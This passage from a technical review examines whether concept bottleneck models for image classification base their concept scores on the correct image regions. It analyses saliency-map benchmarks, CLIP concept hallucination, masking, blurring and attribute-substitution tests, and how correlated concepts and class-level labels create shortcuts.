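| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 | 77.3–82.2% |

A box of this size would sometimes contain the right part by chance. If the images are 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, the box covers 16% of the area. If the peak and the body part were both placed at random, the hit rate would fall to about 13%, because a box near the edge extends beyond the image. The true chance level also depends on where bird parts tend to lie in a cropped photograph, so 13% to 16% is a rough guide.

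The transformer models all scored close to chance. Standard CBMs on convolutional networks did slightly better than chance. Post-hoc CBMs on convolutional networks scored two to three times the chance level, but even the best of them missed the part more than half the time. Class accuracy did not reflect these differences. The standard CBM with the lowest score, 11.7, had the highest class accuracy of the eight standard CBMs.

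Huang and colleagues conclude from the results that most concepts in a standard CBM are untrustworthy. However, a score of 22 could mean that the maps always locate a fifth of the concepts, or that they locate every concept a fifth of the time. The score also depends on the map method. The researchers chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave the best results for the existing models, so another method in the same family would have given those models lower scores. The transformer scores are the hardest to interpret because Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks. In a transformer, attention lets every cell collect information from the whole image, so a cell's position may be a poor guide to where its information came from.

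### Concepts that CLIP finds without seeing them

Many newer CBMs use CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase as the concept score, or as the target for training a model to predict that score. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this similarity reflects what is visible in the image. The paper uses the term "concept hallucination" for CLIP's errors about whether a concept is present or absent. For example, CLIP may score an absent concept as present because the rest of the image suggests it.

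For each test, they chose a concept, such as a body part, and a class that normally has it. They compared pictures of this class with the concept visible, pictures of the same class without it, and pictures of another class that lacks the concept. They repeated each test ten times with new random images. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept had a higher average CLIP score than images with it. Besides CUB, the tests used ImageNet pictures with annotated object parts and MonumAI, a set of photographs of historic buildings with concepts such as arches and columns.

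| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The CLIP score fell clearly when the class changed but barely moved when only the concept was missing. A 50% failure rate on CUB is what random guessing would give.

For single images, Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image of the same class without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The raw CLIP score reached 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB, and their correction raised these values to at most 0.596.

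The choice of images may be part of the problem. Photographs in which a bird's tail isn't visible are often close-ups, which the researchers acknowledge tend to raise the CLIP score. Pairs of images with the same framing would have been a better test. But even if close-ups explain some of the failures, a CBM that relies on the score would still report a tail that isn't in the picture.

CLIP's evidence can also be mapped, because its image encoder divides the picture into patches and most of the similarity score is a sum of contributions from these patches. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the resulting maps with annotated outlines on ImageNet. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the annotation, divided by the total area the two cover together. Overlap averaged 57% for whole objects and 46% for concepts such as heads and paws.

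The maps classified 71% of pixels correctly for concepts, but pixel accuracy can be high even when a map misses the concept. If a paw covers a tenth of the image, a map that highlights nothing classifies about 90% of pixels correctly. Average precision, a third measure, was higher for concepts than for whole objects (88% against 83%), so the measures don't consistently show that CLIP has more trouble locating parts. Even an accurate map wouldn't prevent hallucination, because the concept score adds up the contributions of all patches, including those outside the concept's local region.

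These errors matter particularly when CLIP supplies the training labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together, distort what the concept predictor learns. Giving a whole class of birds a high "tail" score, whether or not the tail is visible, is the same kind of mistake. Class accuracy would not reveal this mistake, since they found that a bottleneck of random projections can classify about as well as one with real concepts.

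Two other papers proposing new models start from similar observations. According to *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Hwang, 2025), label-free CBMs often rely on unrelated image regions to predict a concept. *SL-CBM* (2026) describes poor alignment between concepts and image regions as a common fault of existing CBMs.

### When the map method is at fault

A wrong map doesn't prove that the model used the wrong part of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two tests that any map method should pass in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared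 its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps barely changed when the weights were random. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The signs of its values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. One reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map.

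This weakens some of the 2021 evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made their main "wing pattern" maps with Integrated Gradients, which might produce roughly the same map, covering the entire bird, for a network with random weights. The "leg colour" maps are better evidence, because maps from the plain gradient, which passed both tests, also missed the leg. LRP may have a similar weakness. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in certain simple networks, a basic version of LRP amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, although Furby and colleagues used a more elaborate mix of rules.

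Passing the tests doesn't make a method reliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet after permanently cutting the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, couldn't affect the prediction. The network still had the right class among its top five predictions for 87% of images. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives nevertheless highlighted objects in the part of the image that the network couldn't use.

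The error arises because Grad-CAM uses one weight per feature map for the whole grid. Suppose the later layers respond positively to hooked edges only in the upper half of the image. The average slope is still positive, so Grad-CAM also highlights hooked edges in the lower half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a small untrained network that the expected map value rises with the brightness of the image patch, even where the network does not use the patch.

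A concept predictor that averages its feature maps and then applies a linear layer doesn't have this problem, because it weights every position equally. The standard CBMs on ResNets in Huang and colleagues' benchmark work this way, though Grad-CAM++ changes the weights somewhat. However, the receptive field of a single cell in the last layer can cover most of the image. A peak at the tail shows that the cell there contributed strongly to the score, but the information in that cell may have come from elsewhere in the image.

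### Evidence that the models are also at fault

Map methods can highlight the right part of an image when the model uses it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs on artificial pictures of three playing cards, with the 52 cards as concepts and accurate labels for every picture. When they again used LRP, the correct card received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance that fell on the cards for most concepts. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. LRP can distinguish grounded concept scores from ungrounded ones, at least on simple pictures, so it is less likely that LRP alone caused the diffuse maps on CUB.

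The same study had mixed results on chest X-rays. The maps for fluid around the lungs fell mostly within the area that radiologists had outlined, while the map for a support device missed the outlined area. Even for the best concept, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance lay inside the outline. But these maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the sanity checks, so the results aren't strong evidence either way.

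Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, applied the linear concept layer to each cell of the feature map separately instead of using gradient-based maps. This gives a value for every concept in every cell, and the average of a concept's values is its score, so the map is part of the model's own calculation. They compared the maps with the annotated body parts for 278 of CUB's attributes. The error was 6.892 for an ordinary CBM and 0.959 for one trained to concentrate each concept in a small area. The error has no natural unit, and it falls when the map values become smaller overall, as they did here. The smaller values probably explain only part of the difference, because total activation fell by a third while the error fell by 86%. The ordinary CBM's poor result is further evidence that the map methods are not the only cause of poor localization, although large receptive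 fields affect these maps too.

Maps can also make a model look better than it is. In a version of the card data with class-level labels, a high share of the relevance for "five of clubs" fell on the right card. But the maps for "five of diamonds" and "ten of hearts" also highlighted the five of clubs, so the model apparently used this card to predict several concepts. On CUB, a model that recognises a bird's species from its head could produce perfect maps for "hooked beak" and "grey forehead" without detecting either feature. A fair test therefore has to compare the maps of different concepts in the same image, which the trustworthiness score doesn't do.

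Even then, a map only estimates what would happen if the pixels changed, and changing them tests this directly. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the Grad-CAM map for "grey forehead" peaked on the underside of a bird. Removing the bird's head lowered the concept score only from 86.4% to 82.7%, which a faulty map method can't explain because this test doesn't use the map.

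## Does a concept score change when its own image region is altered, and stay still when others are?

In bird photographs, hiding the body part a concept names changes the concept's score about as much as hiding another part. A grounded score should change a lot when its own part is hidden and hardly at all when another part is. The main weakness of tests that alter images is that the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data.

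### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues defined three measures that alter the picture in different ways. Let $g_j(x)$ again be the score of concept $j$ for picture $x$, $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ the concept's local region, and $k$ the number of concepts.

Locality leakage is the largest change in a score that anyone can cause by altering only pixels outside the region, averaged over the concepts:

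$$h_{\text{leak}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' = x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|.$$

Locality intervention uses real pictures. It compares $x$ with other pictures in the dataset $X$ that have the same label $c_j$ for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score:

$$h_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' \in X,\ c_j(x') = c_j(x)} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|.$$

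Locality masking covers a region with a constant colour, usually black. Let $M_i(x)$ be the picture with the region of concept $i$ covered, and $S_j$ the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept $j$. Relevant masking covers the concept's own region, and irrelevant masking covers the regions in $S_j$ one at a time:

$$h_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)|, \qquad h_{\text{irr}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} |g_j(M_i(x)) - g_j(x)|.$$

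Relevant masking should be high and the other three values low.

Suppose a picture shows a square on the left and a triangle on the right, and a model scores the concept "the left shape is a square" as $0.7a + 0.3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are a square detector's responses to the left and right halves. The detector outputs 0 for triangles and black areas, 0.8 for ordinary squares, and 1 for a specially computed pattern. The score for this picture is therefore 0.56.

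An attacker who fills the right half with the special pattern raises the score from 0.56 to 0.86, so the leakage is 0.30. Another picture with squares on both sides scores 0.80, so the intervention value is 0.24. Blacking out the left half lowers the original score to 0, so relevant masking is 0.56. Blacking out the right half changes nothing because the triangle there already gave a response of 0, so irrelevant masking is 0 for this picture even though the model gives the wrong half 30% of the weight.

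A concept score that was always 0.5 would produce a perfect 0 for leakage, intervention and irrelevant masking, so low values on these measures mean little without the value for relevant masking.

### Shapes that give no clue about each other

Raman and colleagues measured leakage on their artificial pictures, which had one, two, four or eight positions for independent squares and triangles. Each position had two concepts, "is a square" and "is a triangle".

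In their convolutional networks, leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers, despite perfect concept accuracy. The deeper networks also had more parameters and larger receptive fields, so the researchers varied depth while keeping one of these constant. Leakage never fell as depth increased from four layers to seven, and seven-layer networks still reached 1.0. The researchers concluded that depth was the main cause of the leakage.

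That conclusion doesn't extend to all networks. In fully connected networks with ten units per layer, leakage was 0.80 with one layer, 0.47 with two and 0.74 with three. Width mattered more in one-layer networks, where leakage rose from 0.63 with five units to 0.97 with fifteen. These averages are rough, with standard deviations of up to 0.40. The receptive-field control also covers only the convolutions, so the network can still use the whole picture if later layers combine all positions.

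Training does little to prevent high leakage, even when the shapes are independent. During training, the pixels outside a concept's region show only the background and ordinary squares and triangles, so the concept loss doesn't penalise a network for reacting to other patterns there. Projected gradient descent searches for such patterns. A leakage of 1.0 therefore shows that someone could control the score from outside the region, but not that the network normally relies on the neighbouring shape.

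The main version of the measure also has no perturbation budget, and the more limited variant only penalises distance from the original picture. A heavier penalty lowered leakage, but Raman and colleagues still found slightly altered pictures with leakage near 1. Because the variant uses a penalty instead of a fixed budget, its results can't be compared with an attack at 2/255.

### Attempts to train leakage away

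Changing the training procedure didn't solve the problem. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9. Stopping earlier reduced leakage but also accuracy, and no stopping point gave both perfect accuracy and low leakage.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar drawback. On pictures with two shapes, a large penalty reduced the leakage of a seven-layer network to 0.5, but the network then made more mistakes.

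After adversarial training, leakage still ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on depth. It stayed at 0.8 or higher in networks with six and seven layers, and the training increased it in shallow networks. These results are consistent with the success of adversarial training against small perturbations of bird photographs, because resisting faint noise across a whole image is a different task from ignoring arbitrary changes in one part of it.

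Neither adding noise to the images nor adding a direct connection from the image to the class prediction changed the pattern. Other researchers had proposed the direct connection as a remedy for concept leakage, in which class information flows into concept scores.

### Comparisons between real pictures

Locality intervention gave much lower values. The score was 0.06 on the eight-shape pictures when training included half of the available concept combinations, and 0.14 on both CUB and a set of everyday photographs. More varied training data lowered it further. Compared with the leakage results, these values suggest that the networks for the artificial pictures mostly ignored ordinary changes in the other shapes, although unnatural patterns could mislead them.

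Locality intervention is a poor test of grounding because it doesn't hold the pixels in the concept's region fixed, so a score may change for a good reason. For example, one photograph may show a hooked beak in sharp profile and another a blurred beak from the front. A good model should have less confidence in the hooked-beak concept for the blurred photograph.

An ungrounded model can also get a perfect intervention value of 0. When concepts are labelled by class, a model that recognises the species and looks up its concepts in a table gives the same score to any two pictures with the same label. The measure mainly reflects how consistently the scores follow the labels.

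The value of 0.14 for CUB is also surprisingly low for a maximum. If the model confidently missed black wings in just one of the photographs labelled "black wing", most of the other photographs with that label would have a largest difference close to 1 for that concept. The reported values therefore probably come from a smaller set of comparisons than the formula implies.

### Black patches on birds and everyday objects

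For birds, Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around a part's annotated position. The mask reached up to 30% of the image width from that point, but included only pixels closer to this part than to any other. The everyday photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset with a box around each object. The concepts there were the presence of ten randomly chosen object types, such as bowls and spoons, and the masks covered the objects' boxes.

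For a plain CBM on CUB, relevant masking changed the concept score by 0.113 and irrelevant masking by 0.107, so it made almost no difference which part the mask covered. On COCO the values were 0.144 and 0.095, which means that covering the object itself changed its score about one and a half times as much as covering another object. The paper's text gives the CUB gap as 4.7%, which must be a relative difference, because the gap is only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

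The relevant-masking value of 0.113 is by itself weaker evidence of poor grounding than it seems, because the formula averages over all 112 concepts and a bird lacks most of them. If a bird has no red belly, hiding its belly should leave the "red belly" score near 0. If a fifth of the concepts were present, and hiding each part lowered the scores of its present concepts from 1 to 0 without affecting absent concepts, relevant masking would still be only 0.2. The small gap between relevant and irrelevant masking is much better evidence of poor grounding.

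The result doesn't seem to depend on the colour of the mask. Raman and colleagues also filled the hidden area with the average pixel values of the training images and found the same pattern. Masking the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by 0.10.

Another test varied the mask size for tail colour and tail shape, using only predictions that were at least 75% confident. Here the mask covered everything within its radius, including pixels closer to other parts. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest left most of the model's confidence intact. Tails are hidden in some of the training photographs, so the model may have learned to infer tail colour from the chest.

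### Models on which the measures disagree

The comparison of CBM variants shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A dash means that the researchers did not measure leakage.

| Pictures | Model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
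| CUB | Plain CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the artificial shapes, the plain CBM has the worst possible leakage but the best masking results. Its relevant masking of 0.500 is what a perfectly grounded model would get. If the model always gives a blacked-out position the same "square" score $p$, the score changes by $1-p$ when the position held a square and by $p$ when it held a triangle. With equally common shapes, the average is

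$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $p$.

The CEM has lower leakage than the plain CBM, at 0.724, but its irrelevant masking is 0.355, about seven times as high. Covering the wrong shape changes the CEM's scores almost as much as covering the right one. The two measures favor different models, but both results can be correct, because leakage measures the worst pattern an attacker can find, while masking measures the response to one simple change. The masking values for the shapes need some caution because, according to the table's caption, the researchers left this test out.

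Raman and colleagues' masking results on photographs don't support their recommendation to use CEMs and probabilistic CBMs where possible, as models that can better tell concepts apart. On CUB, the probabilistic CBM's scores barely moved when any part was covered, including the part the concept named. On COCO, the gap between its score changes under relevant and irrelevant masking was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the plain CBM. The researchers describe the probabilistic CBM's gap as wider, which is true of the ratio, since relevant masking changed its scores three times as much as irrelevant masking.

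A small change in a score can also correspond to a larger change in the logit, because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. For example, a logit that falls from 6 to 3 lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.953. A CEM that makes very confident predictions may therefore respond to a mask more than its scores show, and comparing logits would reveal this. But to someone reading the scores, the concept still appears to be present after its evidence has been masked.

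### Blurring the named part

Saralajew and colleagues avoided two of these problems in their audit of CUB. They tested only concepts that were present, so absent concepts couldn't dilute the average, and they blurred parts instead of blacking them out. As controls, they blurred random areas and unrelated body parts.

The audit compares a CEM with a local model that computes each concept score from the best-matching patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Both models learned from class-level labels. The table shows the average drop in concept scores. The values for the two controls are calculated from the differences the audit reports.

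| Blurred area | Local model (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |

Even after adjusting for the models' different score scales, blurring the named part lowered the local model's scores much more than the CEM's, by about 22% of their range compared with about 3%. For the CEM, blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect as blurring the named one, which agrees with the masking results of Raman and colleagues. The blur did affect the CEM, because its predicted species often changed.

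The two models also differ in their networks, image cropping and test images, so comparing them does not measure how much local features improve grounding. Saralajew and colleagues advise comparing effects only within each model.

Even the local model met only one of the two requirements for grounding. Its scores fell when the named part was blurred, but they fell about two thirds as much when an unrelated part was blurred. The average drop from blurring the named part also combines a drop of 0.755 for concepts on the head with one of only 0.135 for concepts elsewhere. This difference fits the audit's other finding that the model often scores wing and tail concepts from a patch on the head.

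### Deleting the named part

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on label-free CBMs in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They drew boxes around the relevant parts of 300 images per dataset, or 100 for skin diseases, and asked the language model GPT-4o which concepts were present. When a concept was present, they set all pixels in its box to zero and measured how much of the concept's score remained.

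On CUB, the scores of a label-free CBM kept 87% of their value on average. Those of VLG-CBM, a variant that uses an object detector to label the concepts in its training images, kept 90%. The researchers' own model, which they trained to find each concept in the right place, kept 79%. The drops in score were as follows:

| Pictures | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
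| CUB | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet animals | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.098 |
| Cars | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.156 |
| Skin diseases | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.273 |

The percentages make the scores look more stable than they are. Before comparing scores, the researchers passed them through the logistic function, which turns even a raw score of 0 into 0.5. If deletion lowers a raw score from 2 to 1.2, the raw score keeps 60% of its value, but the transformed score falls only from 0.88 to 0.77, keeping 87%. The models' raw scores may also have different scales, which would affect comparisons between models.

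The test also has no control, because Jeon and colleagues deleted only the named part. A larger drop could mean that a model relies more on that part or that it is more sensitive to black boxes anywhere. The locality-aware model had the largest drop on all four datasets, which is encouraging, but they would need to delete equally large boxes elsewhere to show whether the drop is specific to that part.

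### How a mask can mislead the model

A black patch removes information from an image, but it also adds an object that is absent from ordinary photographs. The errors this causes are called *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image, whichever part it was, could make convolutional networks predict the wrong class. The networks seemed to base their predictions on the pattern of the mask instead of the rest of the image.

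*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image model that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

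Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs with a linear function, fitted so that predictions on masked pictures match those on the originals. The correction would be risky in a grounding test because it could restore a "black wing" score after the mask had hidden the wing.

The shape and arrangement of a mask also affect the results. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing random 16-by-16-pixel squares lowered accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first. A mask's outline can reveal what it hides. This could affect the COCO results, where a long, narrow black box might suggest a spoon.

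Missingness bias could explain why covering an unrelated part changes a plain CBM's scores on CUB by 0.107, but it is a less convincing explanation for the tiny gap between relevant and irrelevant masking. If the scores depended strongly on the named part, hiding it should have an effect beyond that of the black patch itself. The gap is therefore more reliable than either value alone, provided that the masks for different parts disturb the model about equally. The blurring test supports this reading, since a blur is less conspicuous than a black patch and the CEM's gap was again close to zero.

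### Changing an attribute instead of hiding it

A more natural test replaces one attribute with another, so the picture still shows a complete bird. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 generated pictures for this test. They show 33 CUB species with attributes those species don't have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could easily have a yellow crown. Early on, they averaged the generator's steps wherever the two pictures were developing similarly, then gradually let the pictures separate. A vision-language model discarded failed attempts, and people checked samples of the rest.

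A grounded model should detect the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. These are the results for models trained on class-level labels:

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Still reports the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Both standard CBMs marked the missing attribute as present more often than the visible one, although they got about 97% of all concepts right on ordinary CUB photographs. The separate networks never marked the missing attribute as present, but only because they marked almost every concept as absent.

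Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is harsh because most CUB concepts are absent from any one bird, so a sensible model predicts "absent" far more than half the time. Comparing the CBMs with people is fairer, as is comparing the new attribute with the old one.

By this second standard, the CEM did much better than the plain CBMs, predicting the new attribute over three times as often as the old one. This is hard to reconcile with the masking and blurring results, in which CEM scores barely changed. Differences between the models may explain the discrepancy. The CEM in this test predicted only 81.3% of CUB's concepts correctly, compared with 94.9% for the one in the audit, and a less accurate model may depend less on recognising the species. The type of edit may also matter, because a new colour gives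 the model evidence for another concept, while a blur only removes evidence.

The researchers also tested CLIP and similar models. Each model had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or answer "none". The larger of two CLIP models chose the new attribute in 45.5% of cases and the old one in 26.8%, while random choice would give 9.3% for each. So CLIP responds to what is visible, but it still chooses the species' usual attribute nearly three times as often as chance. Kazmierczak and colleagues had found almost no response when a part was out of view. Replacing a blue crown with a yellow one is an easier test, because the picture then contains direct evidence against the old attribute.

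The filter may make the test even easier, because it kept only the 10% of pictures in which a vision-language model was most confident of the new attribute. The attribute is therefore probably more conspicuous than in an average photograph. However, the birds are generated and their combinations of attributes are new to the models, and either difference could lower a model's scores even if it uses the right image region. Testing each model on the same generated bird before and after the substitution would separate these effects from poor grounding.

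## Why do concept predictors rely on the wrong image regions?

Concept predictors rely on the wrong image regions because the concept loss depends only on whether each score matches its label, and other regions often predict the label as well as the correct one does. Correlated concepts and class-level labels create these shortcuts, and large receptive fields and joint training make them easier to exploit. When trained with accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts, ordinary CBMs have learned to use the right region, at least on simple images.

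### Predicting one concept from others

If a dataset contains cherries but no strawberries, every red fruit in it is also round, and a model can predict "red fruit" from the shape alone. Raman and colleagues proved a theorem about such cases. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, but not concept $j$. Call a rule of the form "if concept $i$ has the value $r$, then concept $j$ probably has the value $q$" a clue. The theorem requires $s$ clues about known concepts, each of which satisfies

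$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P(c_i = r) \ge \beta.$$

A clue is therefore wrong in at most a share $\alpha$ of the pictures to which it applies, and it applies to at least a share $\beta$ of all pictures. Under these conditions, some predictor of concept $j$ uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ accounts for errors from wrong clues, and $(1-\beta)^s$ accounts for errors on pictures to which no clue applies. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten clues, the error bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.078$, so the predictor would be right about 92% of the time without using the concept's own region.

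However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that the individual clues don't apply, which is valid only if the clues are independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. If all ten clues apply to the same 30% of pictures, the other 70% have no clue. The second term is then $1-\beta = 0.7$ and the bound is 0.75, which is useless because always giving the more common answer is wrong at most half the time.

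Independence is also an odd assumption for concepts that all predict the same thing. In the example, two independent clues would both apply to 9% of pictures. Each can be wrong in at most 1.5% of all pictures, so they can't predict opposite values. All ten must then predict the same value, and concept $j$ must have that value in at least 82% of pictures. A predictor that always gave this value would have an error of at most 18%.

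The basic idea holds without the theorem. Suppose that 95% of birds with a blue crown have a blue forehead, and 95% of birds without a blue crown don't have one. A model that copies its "blue crown" score to "blue forehead" is wrong at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't assume independence and needs only one strongly correlated concept. However, it only shows that an accurate shortcut exists, not that training will find it.

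### Experiments with correlated shapes

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested whether training finds such shortcuts. They generated pictures that each contained two to four 3D shapes from a set of six. In the training pictures, they varied how strongly the presence of a torus (a ring) correlated with the presence of an icosphere (a ball with triangular faces). They tested all the models on pictures without this correlation.

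The models recognised the torus equally well at every level of correlation. Their accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and the drop began earlier when they had less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. If each test picture shows two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, a model that reports an icosphere whenever it detects a torus would be right 44% of the time. The icosphere accuracy is therefore close to what would result if the models had learned only the torus and used it for both concepts.

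How accurately the model predicts each concept in a pair seems to depend on how easy that concept is to learn. Accuracy stayed high for the torus and the cone in most pairings, probably because their shapes are distinctive. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, the model learned both only partly, with 66.1% accuracy for cubes and 78.4% for spheres.

A correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on other concepts. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and to 77.2% for cylinders, which were correlated with neither. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy by 21 points for cylinders but barely changed it for cubes. Shared features therefore explain the drop for cylinders, but the shortcut arises even without them.

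Heidemann and colleagues also gave more weight in the loss to pictures that showed only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere and from 75.6% to 83.2% for a cube correlated with a cone. This supports the view that the models fail because the training data contains too few pictures in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The method can't be used at a correlation of 1, because there are no such pictures.

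The usual test set hides the problem. Removing the icosphere from the pictures revealed that a model trained at a correlation of 0.89 had failed to learn it properly. The model's accuracy on test pictures with the same correlation did not reveal this failure.

### Correlations in photographs

In CUB, the most strongly correlated concepts include the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Heidemann and colleagues compared how well models did on test photographs with both concepts of a pair or neither, and on those with only one. A model that recognises each concept separately should do about equally well on both groups. On average, the stronger the correlation, the worse the models did on photographs with only one concept. For the most strongly correlated pairs, those photographs are rare and show unusual birds, so they might also be harder for other reasons.

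After the bill was removed from a photograph of a bird, the models still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. They did so for two of these three concepts even after the whole head was removed. On a German speed-limit sign, removing the digit 1 barely affected the scores for "number 1" and "number 2", while removing the 2 changed both. These are single examples, but they show the same substitution as the experiments with shapes.

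If correlations cause the problem, more varied training data should reduce it. Results from Raman and colleagues support this. Their locality intervention values fell as they increased the share of a dataset's concept combinations used in training from 25% to 100%.

The results fit the theory, but they don't separate the effect of more varied concept combinations from the effect of more training data. Combinations were left out by deleting every image that showed them, so the models trained on more combinations also had more training images. With class-level labels, each CUB species has a single combination of concepts, so adding combinations would also mean adding species.

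### Labels that reward recognising the species

Class-level labels create the strongest correlation, because the species determines every concept. Saralajew and colleagues audited these labels against annotators' marks for individual photographs and found that the two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% among the pairs where annotators were most certain, about 55% of the total, so uncertain marks aren't the main cause of the disagreement.

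In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. This happens, for instance, when the sexes of a species look different and the majority vote removes the less common plumage. In the remaining cases, the annotator did not mark a concept that the species normally has, often because the body part was out of view.

Agreement is much lower for concepts that the class-level labels mark as present. Bader and colleagues checked 17 such attributes and found that annotators had marked them in only 57.5% of the photographs. Overall agreement is higher because most birds lack most concepts, and the two kinds of label usually agree when a concept is absent.

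A model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would therefore get only 82% of the class-level labels right, while a model that recognises the species can get them all. The CBM and the CEM in the audit got about 95% of these labels right. When Saralajew and colleagues tested the same models against the annotators' marks, both scored 81%, about what a model would get by reproducing the class-level labels.

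Some of the disagreement must come from careless annotators, whose mistakes the majority vote corrects. A perfect observer might therefore agree with the class-level labels more than 82% of the time. When CBMs and CEMs were trained on the labels for individual photographs, they correctly predicted about 80% of such labels on new photographs, but 84% of the class-level labels. The models may have averaged out the annotators' errors, or they may still have recognised the species and predicted its usual attributes.

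### The head as a stand-in for other parts

To find out which part of the bird such a model uses, Saralajew and colleagues returned to their local model. Each of its scores comes from a single patch, so they didn't need a saliency method. They compared the position of the patch with the annotated position of the body part, using a measure called the percentage of correct keypoints:

$$\mathrm{PCK}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\|u_n - v_n\|_2}{D} < a\right].$$

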